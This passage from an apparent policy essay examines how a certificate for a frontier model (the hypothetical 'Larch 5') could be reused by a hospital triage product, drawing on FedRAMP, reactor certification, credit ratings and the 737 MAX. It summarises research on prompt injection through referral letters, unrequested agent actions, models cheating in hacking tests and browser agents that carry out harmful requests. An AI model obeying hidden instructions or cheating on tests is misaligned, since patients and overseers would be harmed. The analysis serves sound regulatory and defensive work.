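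Companies complained for years that agencies repeated the assessments anyway. In 2022 Congress responded with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, under which an assessment "shall be presumed adequate" when an agency makes its own decision. The agency still makes that decision and remains responsible for its own security. Its head can add requirements, but only after determining that there is a demonstrable need for them. So an official has to give a reason for requiring more tests, but not for accepting the assessment.

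Under FedRAMP, a provider's paperwork includes a table that assigns each control to the provider, the customer agency or both. The provider guards the data centre and patches the servers, while the agency decides which employees get accounts and closes the accounts of those who leave. Secure login is typically shared, because the provider has to offer a second login step and the agency has to switch it on.

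The Larch 5 certificate could come with the same kind of table:

| Task | Frontier developer | Triage company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep input filter 12 switched on | Does it | Confirms it at each release | – |
| Label outside documents as documents | – | Does it | – |
| Keep handwritten letters away from the model | – | Builds the sorting step | Has a nurse read them |
| Limit the model to five tools | – | Does it | Doesn't connect others |

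A row in which nobody does anything is a gap, and the medical regulator can spot it without understanding how the model works.

Federal agencies have made increasing use of FedRAMP authorisations, but not for all their cloud services. In December 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of authorisations used by the 24 largest agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. A second GAO report found a further rise of about 60% by April 2023. But 15 of the 24 agencies told the GAO in 2019 that they also used cloud services outside the programme. One used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 between them.

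Reuse was therefore growing quickly before Congress created the presumption, so the presumption can't have caused that growth. The GAO's figures show that agencies will accept other people's tests on a large scale while remaining responsible for the result, but they don't measure how much checking each agency repeated when it reused an authorisation, which matters more for savings than the number of authorisations.

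FedRAMP's requirements are easier to check than a model certificate's would be. Most of them concern how a company runs its computers, and an assessor can verify them from records and settings. An AI service can also hold a FedRAMP authorisation, but the authorisation covers how well the operator protects data, not whether the model's answers are right.

### A closed issue: certified reactor designs

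American nuclear law goes further. Under Part 52 of its regulations, which dates from 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design before anybody has chosen a site. It does so by formal rule, after public comment. A utility can then cite the design in its application to build a plant, and the NRC "shall treat as resolved" the matters it settled during certification. Opponents of the plant can't ordinarily reargue them at the licensing hearing. The NRC can change a certified design only by making another rule, on limited grounds such as protecting the public or correcting a material error.

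The certificate works as a legally binding assume-guarantee contract that covers the reactor's design but not its site. For example, Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor is designed for earthquakes that shake the ground at up to 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity. The utility must show that its site stays within that limit. Before loading fuel, it must also prove through hundreds of inspections and tests that it built the plant as designed.

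Two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, were the first to test the system on the AP1000. The NRC approved an amended version of the design in December 2011 and voted for the Vogtle licence the following February, eleven months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Four commissioners voted in favour. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would incorporate the lessons of the accident before it operated. "I cannot support issuing this license as if Fukushima had never happened," he said. The majority dealt with those lessons separately, and a month later the NRC acted on the new evidence through orders to the whole industry rather than through the licence.

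A closed issue can also turn out to have been resolved incorrectly. After the AP1000 reactor design was certified, engineers found that less condensed water would return to the emergency cooling tank than the certified analysis had assumed. Duke Energy, which wanted to build two of the reactors in Levy County, Florida, then had to request an exemption from the certified design to fix the problem.

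Closing issues still makes sense for reactors. A plant costs billions of dollars, and few lenders would finance one if an opponent could reopen the design of the containment building after it was built. A plant's design also stays much the same for decades, whereas a frontier model may change within months and is cheap to test again by comparison.

### Which strength suits which guarantee

The difference between a presumption and a closed issue is small in money. Suppose that 100 products rely on the guarantee about hidden instructions, and a fresh test costs $50,000 per product. (Both figures are invented.) Closing the issue saves all $5 million. Under a presumption, regulators might find good reason to demand a fresh test for five of the products, and the saving is

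(100 − 5) × $50,000 = $4.75 million.

Closing the issue saves another $250,000, but regulators give up the five tests they had most reason to run. The presumption is better if those tests prevent more than $50,000 of harm each on average, which seems likely for a product that decides how long a heart-attack patient waits.

A certificate that serves only as information has the opposite problem. An official who skips a test gains nothing personally and will be blamed if the test would have found a fault. Without a legal presumption that gives them a defensible reason to stop, cautious officials will keep testing, and the reusable share of checks will stay close to zero.

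The law should therefore create a presumption that the guarantees about hidden instructions and unrequested actions hold, but only after the triage company has shown that its product meets the conditions of use. The regulator could rebut the presumption with a reported failure, an unusual feature of the product or a published attack that the certificate doesn't cover. Larch 5's certificate doesn't guarantee that the model will give an honest account of what it has read, so on that point the certificate can only serve as information.

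It is reasonable for the certificate to settle the issue of chemical weapons, because a medical regulator has neither the clearances nor the expertise to repeat those tests and would gain little from the power to do so. But the top-level regulator should be able to reopen the issue at any time, without the slow rule-making that the NRC needs. A lighter procedure suits products that can't do much harm, such as a version of the assistant that only books follow-up appointments.

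### What the proposals for AI would do

Under the registry of cleared open-weight models that Thomas proposes, a company deploying a cleared model would not have to repeat the government's safety tests, but it would have to sign a statement that it had not made the model less safe by fine-tuning it. Thomas puts duties on the companies that deploy the models because the developers of foreign open-weight models have no incentive to comply with American rules. If a model fails the tests, whoever submitted it could propose a fix and pay for a second test.

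The signed statement is a good idea, since it covers the one fact that the government's testers can't observe. But a company that has fine-tuned a model may not know whether the fine-tuning weakened anything. It would be safer for the company to declare either that it did not fine-tune the model or that it did and then repeated a specified set of tests, because it would know whether either statement was true.

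Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would instead put a duty on customers. Developers would register frontier models with the government, and commercial buyers would have to check that the registration is valid. Buyers who didn't would face penalties, as employers do when they fail to check that someone may legally work. The government could then stop a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration, particularly if customers' software checked the register each time it called the model.

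To register a model under this scheme, developers would only have to tell the government, in confidence, about its size, training data, test results and known risks. They would not have to run any particular test, let alone pass one. The triage company could face a penalty for using an unregistered model, but it would learn nothing about a model's safety from its registration. That is defensible for a scheme meant to inform the government, as long as nobody mistakes registration for approval, a mistake salespeople will be tempted to encourage.

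Under the reciprocity agreements that Google proposes, models verified by the American industry body would be "automatically verified" in partner countries. Thomas agrees that reciprocity is the lasting solution for foreign models, with each country testing its own firms' models. On the scale of legal effects, automatic verification would make the matter a closed issue, which partner countries would not re-examine. Verification would establish very little at first, because the early audits Google proposes would cover only developers' procedures.

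Older agreements between countries are more cautious. Since 2014, the worldwide arrangement on Common Criteria certificates, the kind used for bank-card chips, has required most member countries to accept each other's general certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels. A smaller group of European countries accepts the stricter ones. The European Union and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU until July 2019, more than two years after the two sides agreed on the scheme.

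A sensible agreement on AI would follow both precedents. Each country would first examine the other's testing laboratories. It would then accept particular findings, such as a measured failure rate on hidden instructions in English, and decide for itself how much to rely on them in its own hospitals.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, their own purchasing rules and their power to regulate how people and companies use AI. A state insurance commissioner could still set rules for software that handles claims, for example.

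This is close to the division between facts about the model and facts about the product, and is sensible to that extent. But states would lose the right to ask about catastrophic risk without getting a certificate that covers it. The bill would let them read a redacted audit report, but that would only give them information. An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would also become the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

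One awkward case would be a state rule that allows hospitals to use only models that an outside laboratory has tested for resistance to hidden instructions. The rule is addressed to hospitals, but in practice it would require developers to undergo testing. It would probably survive, because the bill protects state rules on deployment and the bar covers only catastrophic risks, though a developer might argue otherwise.

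### How credit ratings became part of the law

For most of a century, financial regulators gave legal effect to certificates issued by others, with disastrous results. These certificates were credit ratings, which are private firms' opinions of how likely borrowers are to repay, graded from AAA down. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, provided the ratings came from firms it recognised. Rules for money-market funds, insurers and banks later used ratings in similar ways.

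By 2002 the rules attached a price to a rating. An American bank had to hold capital equal to 8% of its assets, after weighting each asset for risk. Ordinary home mortgages had a weight of 50%, and securities backed by mortgages had a weight of 20% if they were rated AAA or AA. For every $100, the bank therefore needed

- 0.08 × 0.50 × $100 = $4.00 of capital for the mortgages themselves;
- 0.08 × 0.20 × $100 = $1.60 for the highly rated securities.

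The rating saved the bank $2.40 whether or not it was accurate. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy had argued in 1999 that rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences", which customers valued more for satisfying rules than for the information they contained. The sellers of the securities also chose and paid the agencies.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported that Moody's alone had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006. The agencies had badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, so thousands of ratings failed for the same reason at the same time. Because bank capital rules relied on the ratings, each downgrade also increased the capital that banks had to hold, when capital was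 hardest to find.

In 2010, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and replace those references with a standard of its own. Congress wanted regulators and investors to stop using ratings in place of their own judgement. Since 2013, the replacement standard for bank investments has required a bank to satisfy itself that a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to pay. The bank may still consult ratings but can't rely on them alone, which means a good deal more work for a small bank.

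AI regulators can't simply ban reliance on certificates in the same way. The triage company can't examine Larch 5's weights as a bank can study a borrower's accounts, so a ban would leave it with nothing better to rely on. A guarantee is also easier to check than a rating, because it specifies a failure rate that testers can measure again next week. But as with ratings, a certificate could still acquire a value unrelated to its accuracy through the gradual accumulation of rules that are each harmless on their own.

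China already has a small example. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area pays up to half of what a company spends on using AI models, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. According to its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, the model service must have a national filing. This is a reasonable precaution for a subsidy office, but it makes the filing valuable for reasons unrelated to how well the model did on its tests.

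Careful drafting would reduce the danger. A medical rule should require, say, that the product obey hidden instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, and accept a certificate as one way of showing this, rather than require "a certified model". A developer with good evidence and no certificate could still sell to hospitals, and the certificate would be worth only as much as the test it replaces. The rule should also lapse after a few years unless the medical regulator has compared the certified rate with the failures hospitals reported.

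Finally, the medical regulator should keep enough money and staff to run fresh tests on a few products chosen at random. With 300 products on the market, it might test 15 a year. If a guarantee were false in one product in five, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 96%.

Fifteen tests at $50,000 each would cost $750,000 a year.

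## Reviewing a product built on a certified model

When the triage company applies to the medical-device regulator with the Larch 5 certificate attached, the reviewer should consider the assistant's hazards before reading the certificate. A reviewer who reads the certificate first will tend to look into the problems it mentions, which don't include the worst hazard, a dangerously ill patient being sent back to the waiting room.

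### Working through the hazards

The reviewer lists the ways the assistant could hurt somebody and marks those that a guarantee covers. For each marked hazard, the reviewer checks that the product meets the conditions of use and that the guaranteed rate is low enough for that harm. For everything else, the triage company has to supply evidence about the product itself.

| Hazard | Guarantee for Larch 5 | Conditions to check | Evidence to demand from the triage company |
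|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant rates a heart attack as routine | None | – | Results on past patients with known diagnoses, then a trial run in a hospital |
| A sentence hidden in a referral letter lowers a patient's urgency | The model obeys fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Labelled as a document; typed English; up to 20 pages | Error rates of the labelling and sorting steps |
| The assistant opens or alters another patient's record | Fewer than 1 in 500 tasks | One agent; at most five tools | Proof that the records system blocks access to other patients |
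| The summary omits an allergy noted on page 40 | None | – | Tests on long files; a log that shows the doctor which pages the model opened |
| Nurses accept a wrong urgency level without thinking | None | – | A study with working nurses that includes deliberately wrong suggestions |
| The assistant does worse for patients who speak little English | None | – | Separate results for these patients |
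| The frontier developer changes the model overnight | Same build until August 31, 2027 | The company requests build 5.1.88 by number | Release records |
| The service fails on a Saturday night | None | – | A rehearsed return to manual triage |

Only three of the eight hazards have a guarantee, and one of those guarantees is too weak even though the product meets its conditions. At the certified limit of 1 in 500 tasks, a hospital that sees 300 emergency patients a day, with one task for each, could have an unrequested action about every other day. The sensible fix is outside the model: the records system can give the assistant access only to the file of the patient at the desk, so that the model can't open anyone else's.

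The guarantee about hidden instructions saves more work. Suppose the regulator will tolerate one obeyed instruction in 500. Without the certificate, the company would need to test the finished product on about 1,500 separately written malicious letters and see no failures. The certificate accounts for half of that allowance, so the company has to show that fewer than about 1 letter in 1,000 gets past the labelling and sorting steps unlabelled or outside the certified types. That requires checking 3,000 letters and finding no errors, but they can be ordinary letters from the hospital's files. A program can check the labels, and a clerk who spends a minute on each letter looking for handwriting would finish in 50 hours.

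Each limit has 95% confidence, so the reviewer can be only 90% sure that both hold. Attackers may also use the kinds of letter the certificate excludes, so the reviewer should add some letters designed to fool the sorter.

### The FDA's grid for risk

No medical regulator has a certificate like this to work with yet, but the US Food and Drug Administration has described how it might review medical devices that use generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, and the paper leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

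The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first is what the function does, which ranges from giving information to directing somebody to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) repeats some of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

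The triage assistant directs action, and a wrong urgency level can kill a patient, so it would be near the top of the grid even though a nurse makes the final decision. A disclaimer wouldn't move it down, because the FDA suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less of an instruction. The agency would also count both overestimates and underestimates of urgency as errors, because an assistant that rated every patient as urgent would never miss a heart attack but wouldn't get those patients seen any sooner.

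The paper doesn't tell companies what a position on the grid would require of them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not assign a level of evidence to each region, or explain how the grid relates to the three risk classes in existing device law. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It worries that a small difference in how a company describes its device could lead to a large difference in burden, and that companies would then design around the boundaries rather than the risks. The worry is reasonable, and worked examples would take little work to write.

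The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier just because its user is a patient. The FDA's argument is better: patients often cannot check the output, as the study by Bean and colleagues suggests. But the Chamber is right that a tool that collects questions for a patient's next appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change a dose tonight.

### Testing the device, then trying it on patients

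The FDA compares its approach to testing with the way doctors qualify, through exams followed by supervised practice. The exam part is benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of test cases away from patients. According to Innolitics, the paper lists ten elements from which the agency would choose according to the device's use and risk:

- Three concern safety: whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended task, and admits uncertainty.
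- Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication.
- Two concern whether performance holds up, first when somebody rewords or repeats a question, and then across groups of patients with different dialects or reading levels.
- One applies only to agents, and covers matters such as noticing when a tool has failed and stopping for a human before an irreversible step.

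The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever grades the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model.

All of this applies to "the final user-facing device", with its instructions, filters and screens in place. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that a company probably can't prove its device is competent using only the underlying model's test scores. The Larch 5 certificate is still relevant to two of the ten elements, because resistance to hidden instructions is part of staying within the intended task, and a low rate of unrequested actions is part of an agent's good conduct. The triage company would have to start from scratch on the other eight.

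The supervised-practice part is called clinical confirmation. The paper describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients. A company can run the device on old cases, run it in a working hospital with its output hidden from staff, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge how it handles real cases, or carry out a prospective study in which it influences care. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

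How many patients is enough? The FDA asks the public this too, and for the triage assistant the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that one arrival in 50 has a condition that must not wait, and the regulator wants to rule out that the assistant misses more than 1 in 100 of these. That takes about 300 such patients with no misses, or

300 × 50 = 15,000 arrivals,

which is 50 days of hidden running at a hospital with 300 arrivals a day. If the assistant misses even one, it takes longer. Old cases are much quicker, since the company can select the 300 patients from the records of several hospitals.

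But neither old cases nor a hidden run can show how nurses use the assistant's suggestions, because the nurses never see them. A nurse might catch most of its mistakes, or might stop checking after a month of good suggestions. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA recognises this and may assess the human and the AI together. The FDA should require such an assessment for a product like this one, at least in a simulated emergency department.

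Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds this less new than the terms suggest. She thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification (checking that a device meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets its users' needs), which device makers already do. Her sharper criticism is that pass marks should come from the device's design requirements, and the paper does not discuss how to write these for a device whose output varies. A certificate would help a little by giving designers a figure to work from, such as a rate of 1 in 1,000.

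### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics is enthusiastic about this approach, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of a model in one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies, but it is right that a study covers only one version of any model that changes every few months.

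Earlier FDA guidance also allowed evidence from after the sale to fill gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it. The FDA showed the same caution this spring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It refused to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale, even though it had cleared similar devices in the past.

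For some of the triage assistant's hazards, the regulator could accept less evidence before deployment in exchange for monitoring afterwards. The hospital's logs will show every record that the assistant opens, so monitoring would soon reveal whether it opens the wrong ones. But monitoring may not reveal missed heart attacks, because a patient whom the assistant rates as routine may give up waiting, go home and die there without the emergency department ever hearing of it. The regulator should therefore want most of the evidence on missed heart attacks before the assistant is used with patients.

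### A master file for foundation models

The paper's closest equivalent to a certificate is a proposed master file about the model. The FDA already accepts these confidential files from suppliers of parts and materials. It now asks whether frontier developers could voluntarily submit a "Foundation Model Device Master File". With the developer's permission, the triage company could cite the file without reading it.

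Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what the file could contain:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails;
- results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients;
- its safeguards;
- the developer's commitments about updates, and whether logs are available for audit.

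This is much more useful to a reviewer than the minimum that the EU's AI Act gives to application developers, which includes no test results. It would also spare application developers from trying to reproduce information they don't have.

The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA regulates a device by its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no medical purpose to review. The same model can be safe in a tool that drafts appointment letters and dangerous in one that sets insulin doses. The triage company would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective with its own instructions, users and setting.

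A second reason not to treat the file as a certificate is that nobody may have checked it. *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (Chen, Leiser and Dworkin, 2025) explains that, under the older system for drugs, the FDA ordinarily reviews a master file only when it reviews an application that cites the file. The same is true of master files on computer models used in drug development, and the agency does not formally approve or reject those files. A master file on Larch 5 would therefore start out as the developer's own account of its model, and the first reviewer to open it might be the one assessing the triage assistant.

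A model developer may have little reason to submit a file, and the FDA itself refers in Question 25 to developers' "limited incentive to disclose". The file gives the developer neither clearance nor the right to advertise anything. It gives a federal agency a written record of the model's failures, along with commitments about updates that the developer may regret when it wants to release a new version. The savings go mainly to application developers, and medical ones are probably a small share of the customers of a company that sells to all industries. Innolitics hopes that openness could become a selling point for model developers who want medical customers. It might for a smaller developer, but a hospital start-up can hardly threaten to stop using the best model on the market because its developer hasn't submitted a file.

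A certificate would change these incentives somewhat. A developer that has already given its test records to the top-level regulator could lodge the confidential annex with the FDA with little extra work, and the FDA would receive results that another public body had checked. The FDA could also promise a shorter review for devices that cite such a file, which would give application developers a reason to press model developers for one. It would need to record its first reviewer's conclusions so that it didn't have to review the same file again for each of fifty products built on Larch 5.

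According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks in the paper whether qualified third parties could keep secret sets of test cases or carry out parts of the competency testing, and it mentions its existing laboratory accreditation scheme as a possible precedent. A top-level regulator could apply to be one of these testers, which might get its findings into device reviews sooner than a new statute would.

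### What happened after the paper

The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the agency to drop broad claims about a device's "competency" and test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Testing specific tasks fits well with certificates that list separate guarantees. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospital and doctor groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That is only partly true of the triage company, which can evaluate its own product but not the model inside it.

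The FDA is considering a policy but hasn't issued one, and Covington warns that doing so could take months or years. The agency published a similar discussion paper on earlier kinds of AI in 2019, and the main guidance took several more years. In the meantime, companies learned what the agency would accept by looking at the devices it cleared.

There are few such precedents for generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way, while Innolitics points to a product by UpDoc that the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025. Both could be right if UpDoc's product was cleared but not yet on sale. The device uses its language model cautiously, to talk with the patient, while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. A reviewer can check that protocol line by line, so the review depends much less on guarantees about the model.

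Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has been working with individual products instead. Its AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, is a regulatory sandbox in which companies, the regulator and the health service test ways of producing evidence before a product is approved. Joining does not count as approval. The MHRA chose five technologies for the first round, and two of them show how a language model's failures can differ between products. One, by Philips, drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The other, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines.

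The main worry with both products was that the model would make things up, but a certified rate at which the underlying model does so would not have been enough to assess either one. A reviewer would need different evidence for each. The radiology tool can leave out a tumour that the radiologist described, so testing it means comparing each summary with the full report. The guideline tool can quote a real guideline for the wrong patient, so someone has to check the quoted guideline against the question as well as the source. Limiting a model to approved documents does not prove that it reads them correctly.

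### How bank supervisors handle a model they can't inspect

In finance, the bank itself reviews the product. The supervisor tells the bank how to control its models and later examines whether the bank did so, but does not usually approve a product such as an AI mortgage adviser before customers use it.

Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied principles on bought-in models to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. A bank that buys a model must satisfy itself that the vendor validated it to the standard the bank applies to its own models. It must also check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit its business, validate its own use of the model, and compare the model's output with what actually happens. A bank can make that comparison for any model, because it knows which borrowers repaid. A certificate would help most with the first requirement,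 because a bank can hardly judge how the developer of Larch 5 validated the model.

American supervisors gave similar advice in 2011. They told banks that couldn't see a vendor's code to ask for the vendor's test results, rely more on their own tests of how the output responds to changed inputs, and plan for the vendor withdrawing the model. The federal banking agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents. A bank that builds a mortgage adviser on Larch 5 therefore has to fall back on the agencies' 2023 general guidance on suppliers. This calls for checks before signing, suitable contract terms and continued monitoring, all in proportion to the risk, and it leaves the bank responsible for whatever the supplier does. Lending law also requires a bank that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons, which a model's certificate can't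 supply.

Supervisors can also reach some suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European authorities designate technology suppliers that are critical to the financial system and can then demand information from them, inspect them and make recommendations. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many banks get their frontier models, but no company whose main business is developing such a model. Britain's comparable rules have been in force since January 2025 but apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had designated none.

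These powers are meant to keep services running and secure. They would help if Larch 5 went offline and thirty banks' mortgage advisers stopped working, a hazard that no medical regulator or single bank can see in full. They would not help a supervisor find out whether the model misreads payslips. A bank therefore needs both kinds of oversight, and a certificate would fill part of the gap between them.

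### What foreign regulators accepted about the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on one another's certificates for decades, mostly with good results. The best-known failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down repeatedly because a sensor gave a wrong reading. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new version handle more like older 737s. It used one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Originally, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the tail's full nose-down travel. It could also act again after the pilots had corrected it.

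The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An office of about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people in Boeing's programme. After the crashes, the FAA convened a panel with experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities. The panel found that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Information about the system was spread across several documents, some of which Boeing had not updated after the 2016 change.

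The delegation failed because of incentives as well as paperwork. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. According to notes from a 2013 company meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. Boeing described it as an extension of an existing system. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

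European regulators approved the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. Under an agreement between the EU and the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted most of the FAA's findings and focused its own review on selected points, such as new features and differences between the two sets of rules. This division of work is sensible as long as somebody flags the right points. MCAS looked like a small change to an old system, so EASA had little reason to select it. EASA relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, so the European approval added almost no further scrutiny of MCAS.

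EASA changed its approach after the Ethiopian crash. It grounded the aircraft on March 12, 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then told the Americans that it would review Boeing's design changes itself, delegating none of the work to the FAA, and would look at the flight controls as a whole and at what pilots could reasonably handle. Its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020. When EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA, it added conditions of its own. Crews could disable a false stall warning that was distracting them, and could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches.

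A medical regulator with a certificate for Larch 5 is in the same position as EASA in 2017. It relies on the top-level regulator, which may have relied on the frontier developer's own tests. The medical regulator should therefore find out who ran each test, and give less weight to a guarantee that only the developer has tested. It should also ask what changed between the test and the certificate, since MCAS became more dangerous after its early safety analysis. If a guarantee depends on what people do, such as a nurse noticing a wrong urgency level within a few seconds, the medical regulator should watch some nurses try it.

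To do any of this, the regulator needs a legal right of access to the test records and the model before something goes wrong. It also needs staff who can use that access. EASA could review the flight controls in 2019 because it still employed flight-control engineers and test pilots, even though it had accepted most American findings for years. A medical regulator will be under pressure to save money by laying off its model testers once certificates arrive. If it keeps five or six of them, they can run the yearly tests on randomly chosen products and interpret the records when a hospital reports that the assistant has done something the certificate had ruled out.

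## Building on a certified model

The triage company should read the Larch 5 certificate before it designs anything, because some conditions of use are easy to meet in the initial design but expensive to meet later. It should then, in order, match the certified configuration, meet each condition, list every change it makes, test the finished product, and keep the records that the medical-device regulator will ask for.

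### Matching the configuration and meeting the conditions

The certificate covers build 5.1.88 on the frontier developer's own service, with input filter 12 switched on. A company can end up using a setup the certificate doesn't cover without noticing. Developers often offer a model under a general name that always points to the newest version, so a programmer who uses that name will get an uncertified build as soon as a new one comes out. A cloud company may resell the model with different filters. The software that sends requests may switch to a smaller model when the main one is busy. The assistant should therefore log the build number with every answer, and hand over to manual triage if the number isn't 5.1.88.

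*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists changes that can't affect a model's behaviour, such as a new file format or different chips, as long as the results are identical. Storing the weights at lower precision, with fewer digits per number, makes a model cheaper to run but can change its behaviour. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers should therefore check that it has the certified file at the certified precision.

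A guarantee, like an assume-guarantee contract, covers the product only while the product meets the conditions. Each condition needs a person responsible for it, an automatic check where one is possible, and a plan for when the check fails. For example, if the assistant has reached the limit of five tools and a hospital asks for another, to order X-rays, the company's release software should block the new version until somebody has removed a tool or tested the product with six.

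### What each kind of change can void

| Change | Example | Guarantees at risk | How to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Finish the task without asking questions" | Unrequested actions; refusals | Repeat the tests with the product's own instructions |
| Retrieved documents | A search of the hospital's clinical guidelines | Hidden instructions; refusals | Label every document and exclude uncertified types |
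| Tools and autonomy | Ordering X-rays without a nurse's approval | Unrequested actions; refusals | Stay within five tools and keep the approval step |
| Fine-tuning | Training on 20,000 past triage notes | Everything about the model's behaviour | Avoid it, or repeat every certified test |
| Other models | A second agent that shares notes with the first | Anything tested on one agent alone | Test the combination |

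The Larch 5 certificate doesn't prescribe instructions, so the company is formally free to write whatever it likes. The company should still repeat the test for unrequested actions with its own wording, because the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated in the hacking exercises that Kouremetis audited.

Retrieved documents can make a model's answers less safe even when they contain no hidden instructions. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without a search tool that added documents to each question. With the tool, Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Even a safe model given harmless documents sometimes gave unsafe answers. Document length can also be a problem, because the guarantee on hidden instructions covers only up to 20 pages and a national guideline on sepsis may run to 200. The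 assistant may retrieve only a ten-page extract, so the triage company should ask the top-level regulator whether the limit applies to the extract or to the whole guideline, and get the answer in writing.

A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may carry them out once it has tools. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) tested models with control of a web browser on 100 harmful requests. Models that refused as chatbots often went ahead as agents. With reworded requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) found leading models surprisingly compliant with plainly malicious tasks that involved tools, even without attempts to get around their safeguards. One likely reason is that safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations.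 Those models are now about two years old, and the gap may have narrowed since. Even so, a refusal rate measured in chat is poor evidence of how often a model will refuse as an agent.

A certificate covers a configuration, and adding a new tool changes that configuration. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify prompts and tools as changes that leave the underlying model unchanged, which is correct as far as the weights are concerned.

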